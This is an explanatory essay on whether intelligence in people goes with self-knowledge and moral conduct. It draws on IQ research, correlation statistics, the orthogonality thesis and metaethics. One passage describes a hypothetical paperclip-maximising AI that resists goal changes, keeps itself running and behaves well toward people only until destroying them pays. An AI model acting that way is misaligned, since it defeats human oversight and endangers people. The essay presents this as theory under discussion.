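# Does intelligence bring self-awareness and good conduct? The orthogonality thesis applied to human minds

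## The question, and how intelligence and conduct are measured

Psychologists have asked for about a century whether more intelligent people know themselves better and treat others better. In 1935 Chassell compiled the evidence from psychology, criminology and sociology in *The relation between morality and intellect*. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, quotes a 1941 paper in which Wiggam called it a scientific finding that moral character rises with intelligence. Wiggam gave no figures for the reliability of his tests of honesty and self-control, and later studies contradicted one another.

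Everyday experience often suggests the opposite. Most people have met someone of obvious brilliance who cannot see his own faults, or who is cruel to those around him. Such people may be exceptions to a real tendency, or there may be no tendency at all. (The theory of artificial intelligence has a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.)

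*The Mad Genius Stereotype* (Baudson, 2016) surveyed 1,029 German adults, a sample representative by age, sex and region, about what they thought gifted people were like. Nearly all of them thought gifted people had more intellectual potential, but about two-thirds also saw them as emotionally troubled and socially difficult. The research Baudson reviewed gives little support to this majority view, since it found gifted people to be about as agreeable, emotionally stable and socially able as anyone else. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, paid for the survey, but that is unlikely to explain a result so unflattering to its members.

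### What intelligence tests contain

The most widely used intelligence test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition, the WAIS-5, came out in 2024. *Measure more with WAIS-5*, a brochure from its publisher, Pearson, lists twenty subtests in five domains. People explain what words mean and what two things have in common (verbal comprehension), rebuild a pattern with blocks (visual spatial ability), work out the rule behind a set of abstract figures (fluid reasoning), hold digits in mind and reorder them (working memory), and match symbols within a time limit (processing speed). Seven of the subtests, which take about 45 minutes, are enough to calculate an overall IQ.

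IQ is a relative score. Pearson set the scale by testing 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and a little over 2% reach 130, the usual threshold for giftedness.

None of the seven subtests gives a person the chance to help, deceive or hurt anyone. The closest subtest in the wider battery is Comprehension, which has questions about social rules and practical situations. It measures whether people know the rules, not whether they follow them, and it is not one of the ten subtests in the primary battery.

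People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem very different. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. The scores are positively correlated. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's later reanalysis of more than 400 studies. Carroll found positive correlations in every study, and in each a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance. That component is called general intelligence, or g, and IQ is an estimate of it.

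Researchers still disagree about why the scores correlate. Spearman thought that every test draws on a single general capacity. Kovacs and Conway (2019) think there is no such capacity, and that different tests share some processes of attention and mental control, which limit performance on all the tests when they are weak. They compare g to socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and rank without causing any of them. Another proposal, mutualism, is that abilities strengthen one another as people grow up. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* offers some support for this. In its cohort of 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with larger vocabularies went on to gain more in reasoning, and the better reasoners gained more in vocabulary.

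The dispute matters for character because, if g is only a summary, there is no single mental ability that we should expect to bring kindness or self-knowledge with it. Kovacs and Conway also point out that the correlations between tests are weaker among high scorers, so ability is less general at the top of the range. A brilliant mathematician may be much weaker even in other mental skills.

Whatever g is, it predicts exam results, illness and death. In *Intelligence and educational achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of .81 between general intelligence at 11 and exam results at 16. Intelligence scores are also stable, correlating at .6 to .7 between the ages of 11 and about 80. In a review, Deary and colleagues report that an advantage of 15 IQ points in youth goes with a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death up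 to several decades later. The correlation with mortality is only .15 to .2, but a modest correlation can matter a great deal across a population. They also warn that intelligence tests miss many human differences, including cognitive ones. The psychologist Keith Stanovich goes further and argues that the tests miss rational thinking.

### Five outcomes that come apart

"Self-aware and good" runs together at least five things.

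Self-knowledge is accurate belief about one's own abilities, character, motives and errors. A chess player may know exactly how strong she is, and know that she is vain, but still miss the boredom on a friend's face. She has little interpersonal sensitivity, which is accuracy in judging what other people feel, think or are like. An interrogator may have plenty of it and use it to find the remark that will hurt most. He has no tact, which here means using an understanding of others to avoid needless offence or hurt. A swindler courting a rich widow can be tactful for months while caring nothing for her. He lacks prosocial motivation, which is caring about others' good for its own sake. Restraint from harm is a separate category because even people with prosocial motivation can do great harm, like the militant who plants a bomb out of real pity for the oppressed.

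*Intelligence and Moral Development* describes a model by the psychologist James Rest that similarly divides moral functioning into sensitivity, reasoning, motivation and character. A person may be strong in one and weak in another. The review also describes a study of patients whose prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. They grew up with normal language and intelligence, yet they shoplifted, behaved in sexually aggressive ways and did not respond to punishment. These cases show that intelligence can develop without restraint, but there are too few of them to show how often this happens in people with healthy brains.

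Keeping the outcomes separate also matters statistically, because a combined score can hide opposite trends. *Of Anchors & Sails*, by Stanek and Ones, pooled a very large body of research on personality and ability. It found almost no overall relation between intelligence and agreeableness, the broad trait of getting along with others. But when Stanek and Ones split agreeableness into compassion and politeness, compassion tended to rise with intelligence, while politeness tended to fall slightly.

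Each outcome is also harder to measure than IQ. Researchers use self-report questionnaires, ratings by acquaintances, tests with right answers (such as naming the emotion in a photographed face), games played for money, and court records. All of these have weaknesses, some of them tied to the traits being studied. For example, an unkind person with little self-knowledge may sincerely report being kind, and a clever offender may stay out of the court records. Motives are the hardest to measure, because researchers can observe prosocial behaviour, meaning voluntary action that benefits others, but not the reason for it.

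Some of the contradictions in the older literature may arise because studies measured different things. Around 1930 Hartshorne and May tested more than 10,000 schoolchildren for lying, cheating and stealing, and found that the more intelligent ones were more honest. In 2016 Beißert and Hasselhorn found no relation between intelligence and moral motivation among 129 German children aged six to eight. They scored the feelings and reasons that children offered about picture stories of theft and bullying, whereas Hartshorne and May tested behaviour, so both results could be right.

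### Corrected correlations, pooled studies and siblings

Every measure contains some error. Its reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and the lower the reliability, the weaker any correlation will look. Researchers often compensate by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose an IQ test with a reliability of .90 correlates at .20 with a kindness questionnaire whose reliability is .60. The corrected correlation is .20 divided by the square root of .54, or about .27. This is an estimate of how closely the traits themselves go together, and it will overstate how well anyone could predict a questionnaire score from an IQ score. (The .81 for school examinations is likewise a relation between underlying traits, with much of the noise in individual tests and papers removed.)

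Corrected figures depend on the data and on what else the researchers correct for, so they deserve some caution. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the corrected correlation between general ability and job performance at .51. A reassessment of twentieth-century data lowered it to .31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett et al., 2023) put it at .22, using studies done in this century.

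A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies on one question. This reduces the effect of chance in small samples, but it cannot correct a poor measure, and individual results may vary widely around the average. Stanek and Ones found an average correlation of -.20 between general ability and test anxiety across 42 samples. The correlations varied so much (standard deviation .22) that the relation was probably absent or even reversed in some settings.

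Neither correction nor pooling can establish that intelligence causes good conduct. Children from secure homes might do better on tests and also behave better, without either causing the other. A within-family comparison rules out some of these explanations, because the things siblings share, such as parents and neighbourhood, cannot be why the one with the higher IQ also behaves better. But ordinary siblings still differ in about half of the relevant genetic variation and have different friends, teachers and illnesses, any of which could be the reason.

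Measurement error can also make sibling comparisons misleading, as Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) showed in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*. They simulated populations in which one trait caused another and family background played no part, then added measurement error. The error shrank the estimates from siblings more than those from unrelated people, because siblings differ less and error makes up a larger share of their differences. With a reliability of .7, a correlation of .4 between siblings and samples of 2,000 pairs, a researcher using the usual significance threshold would have wrongly blamed family background in about 90% of samples. A link that weakens among siblings may therefore still be causal. This problem is smaller with a full IQ test such as the WAIS-5, whose domain scores have reliabilities of .90 to .97, than with the short tests common in large surveys.

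### What a correlation means for one person

Stanek and Ones adopt benchmarks that count a correlation of .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large. A correlation of .30 is large for psychology, but we can infer much less about an individual from it than the word "large" suggests.

A person with an IQ of 130 has about a one in four chance of being below average on a good trait that correlates with IQ at .3. This assumes that IQ and the trait are jointly normally distributed, so each follows a bell curve. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, so people with that IQ average 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. They vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. The population mean is therefore 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, of the group's standard deviations below the group's average, and 26% of a normal distribution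 falls below that point. With a correlation of .1, the chance of being below average is 42%.

| Correlation with IQ | Chance of being below average on the trait at IQ 130 | Chance of being in the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| .1 | 42% | 7% |
| .3 | 26% | 2% |
| .5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| .8 | 0.4% | almost nil |

The same arithmetic explains why personal acquaintance is a poor guide. In a city of a million people, some 23,000 have an IQ of 130 or more. If kindness correlated with IQ at .3, about 5,000 of them would be less kind than the average citizen. With no correlation, about 11,000 would be. In either case everyone would know a story about a brilliant and unpleasant person, and they could not tell from such stories whether kindness and IQ were correlated.

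The claim that intelligence "reliably yields" a good trait is much stronger than the claim that the two are positively correlated. One reasonable reading is that no more than one in twenty people with an IQ of 130 should fall below average on the trait, which requires a correlation of about .64. Intelligence's correlation with success in school examinations meets that standard, but its correlation with job performance, at .22, falls far short, as would a correlation of .3. The weaker claim, that intelligence improves the odds, needs only a positive correlation that holds up across studies. The right-hand column of the table shows that even a modest correlation can make the worst cases considerably rarer. The calculation suits traits that follow a bell curve, as scores on many personality questionnaires roughly do. It suits violent crime badly because most people never commit any, so comparing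 offending rates at different IQ levels is more informative.

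## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and what it would mean among people

The orthogonality thesis claims that a mind could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Its usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can "freely vary".

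Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. IQ tests measure something narrower, so IQ is only a stand-in for the intelligence that the thesis is about. A man who solves abstract puzzles quickly but plans his own life badly is less intelligent in Bostrom's sense than one would expect from his score. Stanovich makes a similar complaint, that the tests miss rational thinking.

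A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to another goal. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because he needs a table and the other because he enjoys the work.

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It would have instrumental reasons to gather raw materials, improve its own reasoning, keep itself running and stop anyone from changing its goal, because each of these leads to more paperclips. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share these instrumental ones. Such an AI might also help people for as long as it needed them, but he warns that its good behaviour would end once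 it expected to do better by destroying them. Similarly, a swindler may charm a widow only until she signs, and because his good conduct is instrumental, it is poor evidence of what he wants.

### Why such agents seem possible

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips, and they would remember to harvest food and eat. The reasoning is the same whether someone wants paperclips for the money or for their own sake, so an agent could in principle do all of this without pay. Such an agent need not be confused about morality. *Orthogonality* describes a maker of tiny titanium cubes that could get top marks in a written ethics exam while choosing its actions only by what would produce more cubes.

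Stuart Armstrong gives a longer argument, in three steps, in *General Purpose Intelligence*. The first is that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist at all. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives, and nothing in the description favours one reward over another. No computer could run AIXI, but suppose an agent with its powers and some odd goal tried to design a successor that could run in our universe and pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks the goal is incompatible with high intelligence must hold that this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail, even with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years to work on the problem.

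Armstrong next considers AIs about as capable as a person. If people can build one at all, he argues, they could give it any goal that some human being has had, if necessary by copying that person's brain. Human goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and people under pressure do an even wider range of things. A man with a gun to his head may put great ingenuity into almost any task, and the gun does not change his intelligence. An AI could work the same way, with a simple component that checks progress towards a goal and punishes a clever component for failure.

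Armstrong then considers whether AIs more intelligent than any person would all converge on a few goals, whatever their designers intended. He argues that this convergence would have to defeat even designers who knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. The comparison is limited, because a general intelligence would know that people are hungry and a chess computer does not. A better argument is that a superintelligent system that only answered questions accurately could advise a human-level AI with any goal, and together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal.

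The first step is hard to dispute, since AIXI's formula leaves the reward unspecified. The last step relies more on intuition about what designers could achieve with a system much smarter than themselves. For AIs that people could build, Armstrong defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little. He does not claim to have proved the thesis itself for those AIs.

Armstrong also concedes that the thesis is literally false. An agent that wants to be much less capable will not stay capable for long, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex for the agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. Neither exception matters much for human conduct, because few people want to be less intelligent and hurting a neighbour is no more complex a goal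 than helping him.

### Hume, and how Armstrong narrows him

David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A man who believes that his neighbour is hungry will bring food only if he also has some desire, which Hume called a passion, that the belief engages. Hume also argued that statements about how things are do not yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do unless an "ought" is already among the premises. If he was right, greater intelligence could correct many of a person's beliefs without changing that person's basic desires.

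Armstrong presents the orthogonality thesis as a narrower analogue of Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. He replaces reason with intelligence, meaning efficiency at achieving goals, and morality with final goals. This makes the claim easier to defend, because some philosophers take "reason" to include good judgement about what is worth wanting. Bostrom illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pain in the normal way except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be superb at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays, which is the only kind of intelligence the thesis requires.

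The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and, as several philosophers have argued, some moral beliefs move people to act by themselves. Bostrom points out that a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, adds that an agent could know what morality requires and be able to reconsider its goals, yet usually have no instrumental reason to change them.

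### Four claims and a misleading word

People who disagree about the orthogonality thesis are often discussing different claims. Four of these claims matter here, and a positive correlation between intelligence and good goals among people would refute only one.

| Claim | Would a positive correlation among people refute it? |
|---|---|
| High intelligence could go with almost any final goal | No, because a correlation describes the minds that exist and leaves open which others could |
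| Some highly intelligent people have cruel or trivial goals | No, unless the correlation were almost perfect |
| Intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among people | Yes |
| Intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the AIs that people build | No, because people may build AIs that are very unlike themselves |

If kindness correlated with IQ at .8, a city of a million people would still have about 30 with an IQ of 130 or more who were less kind than the average citizen. Even a perfect correlation would not show that a brilliant and cruel mind is impossible, because human minds are a small and similar sample of all possible minds. Bostrom gives the example of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem vastly different to us but had nearly identical brains.

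Armstrong lists scientists and mathematicians of very different character as evidence that some people show the combination. They include Darwin, who was humanitarian; Newton, who was vindictive; Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs to strangers; and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. The list shows that high intelligence can accompany terrible conduct, but it is weaker evidence about final goals. By his own account, Kaczynski killed as a means of bringing down industrial society. And because Armstrong picked the names, the list can't show whether such people are rarer among scientists than among everyone else.

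Armstrong nevertheless takes his examples as a hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently, to some extent. That is a claim about correlation, while the thesis he goes on to defend is about possibility. The word "orthogonal" makes the two easy to confuse. In geometry it means at right angles, and in statistics people often use it to mean uncorrelated. Bostrom had in mind a graph on which each point is a possible agent. The axes of a graph can be at right angles even when the things they measure are correlated. If we plot people's heights against their weights, the points cluster around a sloping line, although a man can be both short and heavy.

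The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, state that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation in practice. Yet they later infer from it that we should learn nothing about an AI's goals from knowing how intelligent it is. This does not follow, because if intelligence and goals are correlated in the AIs that people actually build, knowing one gives some information about the other.

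Whether intelligence and goals will be correlated in AIs depends on how people build them and on what happens afterwards. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that the more capable of today's AI models agree more with human moral intuitions, and they credit this largely to deliberate safety training. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, but argues that competition would favour AIs whose goals lead them to expand their own intelligence. Intelligence and goals would then be correlated, but this would not ensure that AIs were kind to people.

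### Weak, strong and oblique versions

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, at least one possible design is an intelligent agent that pursues paperclips. In the strong form, this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or more complicated than other agents, and it faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless it was, since this blind spot would limit its intelligence.

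The same distinction applies to people. Suppose cruel people could stay cruel only by deceiving themselves about their victims. Clever, cruel people would still exist, as the weak form requires, but they would need to deceive themselves in a way that equally clever kind people would not. Better self-knowledge would then tend to make them kinder. If the strong form is true of people, however, a torturer may fully understand himself and his victim and still go on torturing.

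Neither form covers every design. Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, whose goals can concern only its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. No one could easily adapt it to pursue the goal of making diamonds in the world. The human brain is also a particular design, shaped by evolution for life in groups, and there may be goals it cannot easily hold. Nobody seems ever to have lived only for paperclips, for example. An orthogonality thesis about humans therefore has to make the more modest claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal that people have.

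Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "strong" and "weak" differently. In their strong version, almost any combination of intelligence level and final goal is possible in every environment, while in their weak version this is true only in some environments. They argue that an AI surrounded by others of similar power might do best by actually changing its final goals in a way the others could observe, because they would then believe its promises.

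People cannot rewrite their goals at will or open them to inspection, but they live among near-equals who reward trustworthiness. Armstrong thinks that people under pressure from an employer or a captor quickly adopt the imposed goals as their own. If so, a clever person might start being honest because it is useful and come to value honesty for itself. Intelligence and good conduct could then be positively correlated among people even if intelligence alone gave nobody a reason to be good, though this is speculative.

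In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls "diagonal", that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence rises. She calls her own position "oblique". She thinks minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

Taylor argues that people's values depend on their picture of the world. Someone who values free will may learn enough physics to doubt that it exists, and must then decide what, if anything, in the new picture to value instead. She also argues that people who think hard about ethics notice similarities between cases they had treated differently, and adjust their values to fit. A defender of orthogonality could reply that these people always valued fairness and have only learned what it requires. Taylor doubts that every such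 change affects only beliefs and leaves values the same, though she admits that neither side's arguments are mathematically rigorous.

The oblique view is plausible for human beings, since reflection clearly changes what some people say they value and how they live. But the view is no reason to expect that reflection will make people kinder. Taylor denies that it implies superintelligent AIs would be morally good. A person who tries to make his values consistent could do so by caring less about his friends as easily as by caring more about strangers.

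### Hard cases among people

Some goals are open only to people clever enough to conceive them. No one can long to prove a theorem about prime numbers without knowing what a prime number is. So "any level of intelligence" is too broad, because it includes the lowest levels, and Bostrom accepts that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations. Armstrong avoids the problem by making his claim only about high intelligence. A brilliant woman can still want little more than beer and football. Intelligence adds both good and bad goals to those a person could have. A clever person can care about people who will live in a thousand years, or enjoy humiliating someone in a way too subtle for a less clever person to devise.

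Other goals seem to disappear as people learn more. An inventor may give up on a perpetual motion machine once he understands enough physics. If he wanted it for the money, he has dropped an instrumental goal and his final goal hasn't changed. If he wanted it for its own sake, he may still want it after he stops working on it, just as a mother can go on wanting her dead son to be alive. Armstrong even allows logically impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic within classical logic. An intelligent agent with that goal would soon realise that it had to prove logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

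We could tell these cases apart by asking what the person would do if the thing turned out to be possible after all, which behaviour alone does not show. Someone who gives up burglary because he has worked out that it does not pay may have changed only his plans. A study that found fewer burglars among intelligent people would not by itself show whether they cared more about householders.

Most people would also struggle to list their final goals. Bostrom suggests that people often let these goals drift because they do not know precisely what the goals are. Someone who does not much like children at the time may still decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Taylor observes that people can switch between describing their altruism as a means to selfish ends and their selfishness as a means to altruistic ends, without changing their behavior much.

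Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. People meet this test only loosely. A man who is gentle at home and ruthless at work does not reliably produce either kindness or harm. With people, it makes more sense to ask how much and how steadily they care about others' good for its own sake than to look for a single final goal. The human version of the thesis is then that high intelligence can go with almost any degree of that concern.

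The thesis concerns goals, not beliefs, so it has no direct bearing on self-knowledge. If anything, self-knowledge is part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, because an agent that misjudged its own abilities would plan badly. But he sees no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge it cannot use, and he notes that people sometimes value ignorance for its own sake. A surgeon, for example, needs to know how steady her hands are, but she can have a long and successful career without knowing she is vain.

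The thesis also implies nothing about whether intelligent people are better at reading others, which is the skill tact requires. The wish to spare others' feelings is a goal, which may be final, as for a good friend, or instrumental, as for a swindler.

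## Whether understanding right and wrong makes a person act on it

Many philosophers doubt that anyone could fully understand that torture is wrong and feel no reluctance at all to torture. If they are right, and if intelligent people understand right and wrong better than others do, then intelligent people should tend to behave better. The argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true, or reason requires some kinds of conduct and forbids others.
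2. Greater intelligence makes people more likely to find out which.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.
4. This motivation usually prevails over motives that pull the other way.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole argument only a 41% chance. If it fails, intelligent people might still behave better for another reason, such as foreseeing the consequences of being caught.

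In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly takes the worse of two courses. He gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. A man who drinks all night, knowing he will regret it, has then accepted a large future pain for a small present pleasure. Socrates thinks he could do this only by misjudging their sizes, while most people would say he gave in to pleasure. A pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, as nearby objects do, and Socrates thinks someone who had mastered the art of measuring pleasures and pains would not make this mistake.

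On this view, weakness of will is impossible. But the drinker has misjudged his own good, whereas a swindler may judge his own pleasures and pains correctly and still ruin a widow. To explain the swindler, Socrates needs the further claim that injustice harms the unjust person. He defends this claim in other dialogues, but it is much harder to believe.

### Whether intelligence finds moral truths

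Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Kant instead tried to derive moral requirements from reason itself. Suppose a man in debt borrows money by promising to repay it, but doesn't intend to. He could not want everyone in debt to do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises and his trick would fail. He is making an exception of himself, which Kant thought was contrary to reason whatever the man wanted.

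Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, credit Kant with the view that greater rationality or intelligence brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. This fairly describes what Kant meant by reason, but he did not think clever people behave better. Near the start of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he warns that intelligence and wit can be very harmful when the will that uses them is bad. He also thought ordinary people could usually tell what duty requires without any philosophy.

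Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to show that even a completely selfish person contradicts himself if he denies other people's rights. Anyone who acts has a purpose he thinks worth pursuing. He needs freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue any purpose, so he must regard them as necessary. Gewirth infers that such a person must claim a right to them, and that his only ground for the claim is that he is an agent with purposes. Everyone else is also an agent with purposes, so he must accept the "principle of generic consistency", which requires each agent to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as his own.

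If this argument worked, intelligence would help people act well, because intelligent people are good at noticing contradictions. Critics usually object to the step from needing something to having a right to it. A ruthless man can admit that he needs his freedom and will fight for it, that his victims need theirs just as much, and that he does not care. Since he never claimed a right to his own freedom, he can deny others a right to theirs without contradicting himself.

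*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay about AI, gives a simpler reason to expect intelligence to help. Intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, and these could include beliefs about moral facts, if there are any. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog adds that no one can see or touch the truths of calculus, yet an AI capable of taking over the world would surely know them, so it should be able to work out moral truths too. It would then realise that pleasure, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing.

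The comparison is weaker than it looks because a mistake in calculus sooner or later leads to a contradiction or a collapsed bridge, while a person who thinks that only his own family matters may never run into either. Reasoning can make someone's moral views more consistent, but many incompatible sets of views seem internally consistent, and very intelligent philosophers still hold different ones. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, and expects a fully rational agent to see that the day of the week makes no difference. But Parfit's man isn't missing any information, since he already knows exactly how much he will suffer.

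The philosopher Peter Singer gives a more specific account of how reasoning might improve people's values in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compares reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. People who defend their conduct to their neighbours have to offer reasons that the neighbours could accept, so "because it suits me" is not enough. Once they grant that their own interests count for no more than their neighbours', they find it hard to explain why a stranger's should count for less. Steven Pinker took up the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He suggested that the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores, which was steepest on tests of abstract reasoning, helped to reduce violence by making it easier for people to imagine changing places with others.

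Over the same period people also became richer and healthier and traded more, so the historical trend cannot isolate the effect of better reasoning. Singer's account is also incomplete, because people who want to look impartial to their neighbours can use their intelligence to find respectable arguments for what they already intended to do.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that a superintelligent AI could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to produce such a mismatch between intelligence and goals, and he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of orthogonality. (If a right angle stands for no correlation, a correlation of .3 is an angle of about 73 degrees.) His main reason also comes from history. He argues that education has improved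 people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he partly credits it for the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

Aaronson calls the Second World War a test of the orthogonality thesis and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter people. The war is a poor test because Nazi Germany persecuted its Jewish scientists, and many of them fled for their lives and didn't need to judge which side was more moral. The winners also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists too.

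His point about education is better, but someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can agree with it. Most people already care somewhat about others. A child who learns how badly a theft upset its victim may stop stealing because he never wanted to upset anyone. Only his beliefs have changed. The same lesson may have no effect on a child who does not care.

### Whether moral judgement motivates

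Motivational internalism, as Bromwich (2013) defines it, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation depends on something else, such as a desire to do what is right.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) defends a qualified internalism with a case about voting. Suppose a friend persuades a woman just before an election that she ought to vote for the party she has always opposed. If she is a good person, her motivation changes along with her judgement. Externalists explain the change by her standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that this is the wrong motive for a good person, who cares directly about things like honesty and her children's welfare. Externalists reply that there is nothing wrong with wanting to do right, and that someone who has just changed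 her mind on a hard question may have little else to motivate her.

If moral judgements are beliefs, internalism conflicts with Hume's view that no belief motivates anyone without a desire. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, describes the externalist response, which denies that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Other philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that some beliefs motivate by themselves, or that moral judgements share features of beliefs and desires. A further option is to deny that moral judgements are beliefs and say that they express attitudes such as disapproval. This would explain why they motivate, but there might then be no moral truths for intelligent people to find. Anyone who argues that intelligence leads to goodness therefore has to reject or at least qualify Hume's view.

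Neuroscience has not settled the dispute. *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (May, 2012) points out that neuroscience might show that a desire precedes every normal action, but that many of Hume's opponents already accept this. They deny only that the desire must come before the moral belief, since the belief could have produced the desire.

The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is indifferent to them. A loan shark might agree that it is wrong to threaten a debtor's children, explain why to an apprentice, and still threaten the children without reluctance. Internalists often reply that he does not really judge the threat wrong, and means only that other people call it wrong.

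Depression is a harder case for the view that moral judgements motivate people, because a depressed woman may be certain that she ought to visit her sick father and feel no desire to go. Smith allows for this by claiming only that moral judgements motivate people insofar as they are rational in practice, which depression can prevent. The qualification is sensible, but IQ tests do not measure that kind of rationality, and people with high scores can still be apathetic.

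### What psychopathic offenders understand

Philosophers on both sides have looked to psychopathy for a real amoralist. Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct, and clinicians usually assess it in offenders with a checklist scored from interviews and records. (Whether psychopathic people are more or less intelligent than others is a separate question.)

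Early studies by the psychologist James Blair suggested that psychopathic offenders do not judge right and wrong normally. Most people distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Adult psychopaths typically judge the two to be equally forbidden, according to Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, whose *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (2010) gives these examples. But a prisoner who wants to make a good impression has a reason to condemn everything. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) describes a test that made this harder by requiring 109 offenders to choose between the two categories. Total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

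Cima and her colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no convictions. In a typical dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. All three groups were less willing to cause harm with their own hands than at a distance, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know what is wrong but do not care.

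The study was too small to support this conclusion. With groups of 14 and 35 people, researchers have a four in five chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Participants were also asked "Would you...?", so their answers were about what they would do rather than what they think is right. The researchers had IQ scores for only seven of the psychopathic offenders, and these averaged about 82, so the group doesn't appear to have been highly intelligent.

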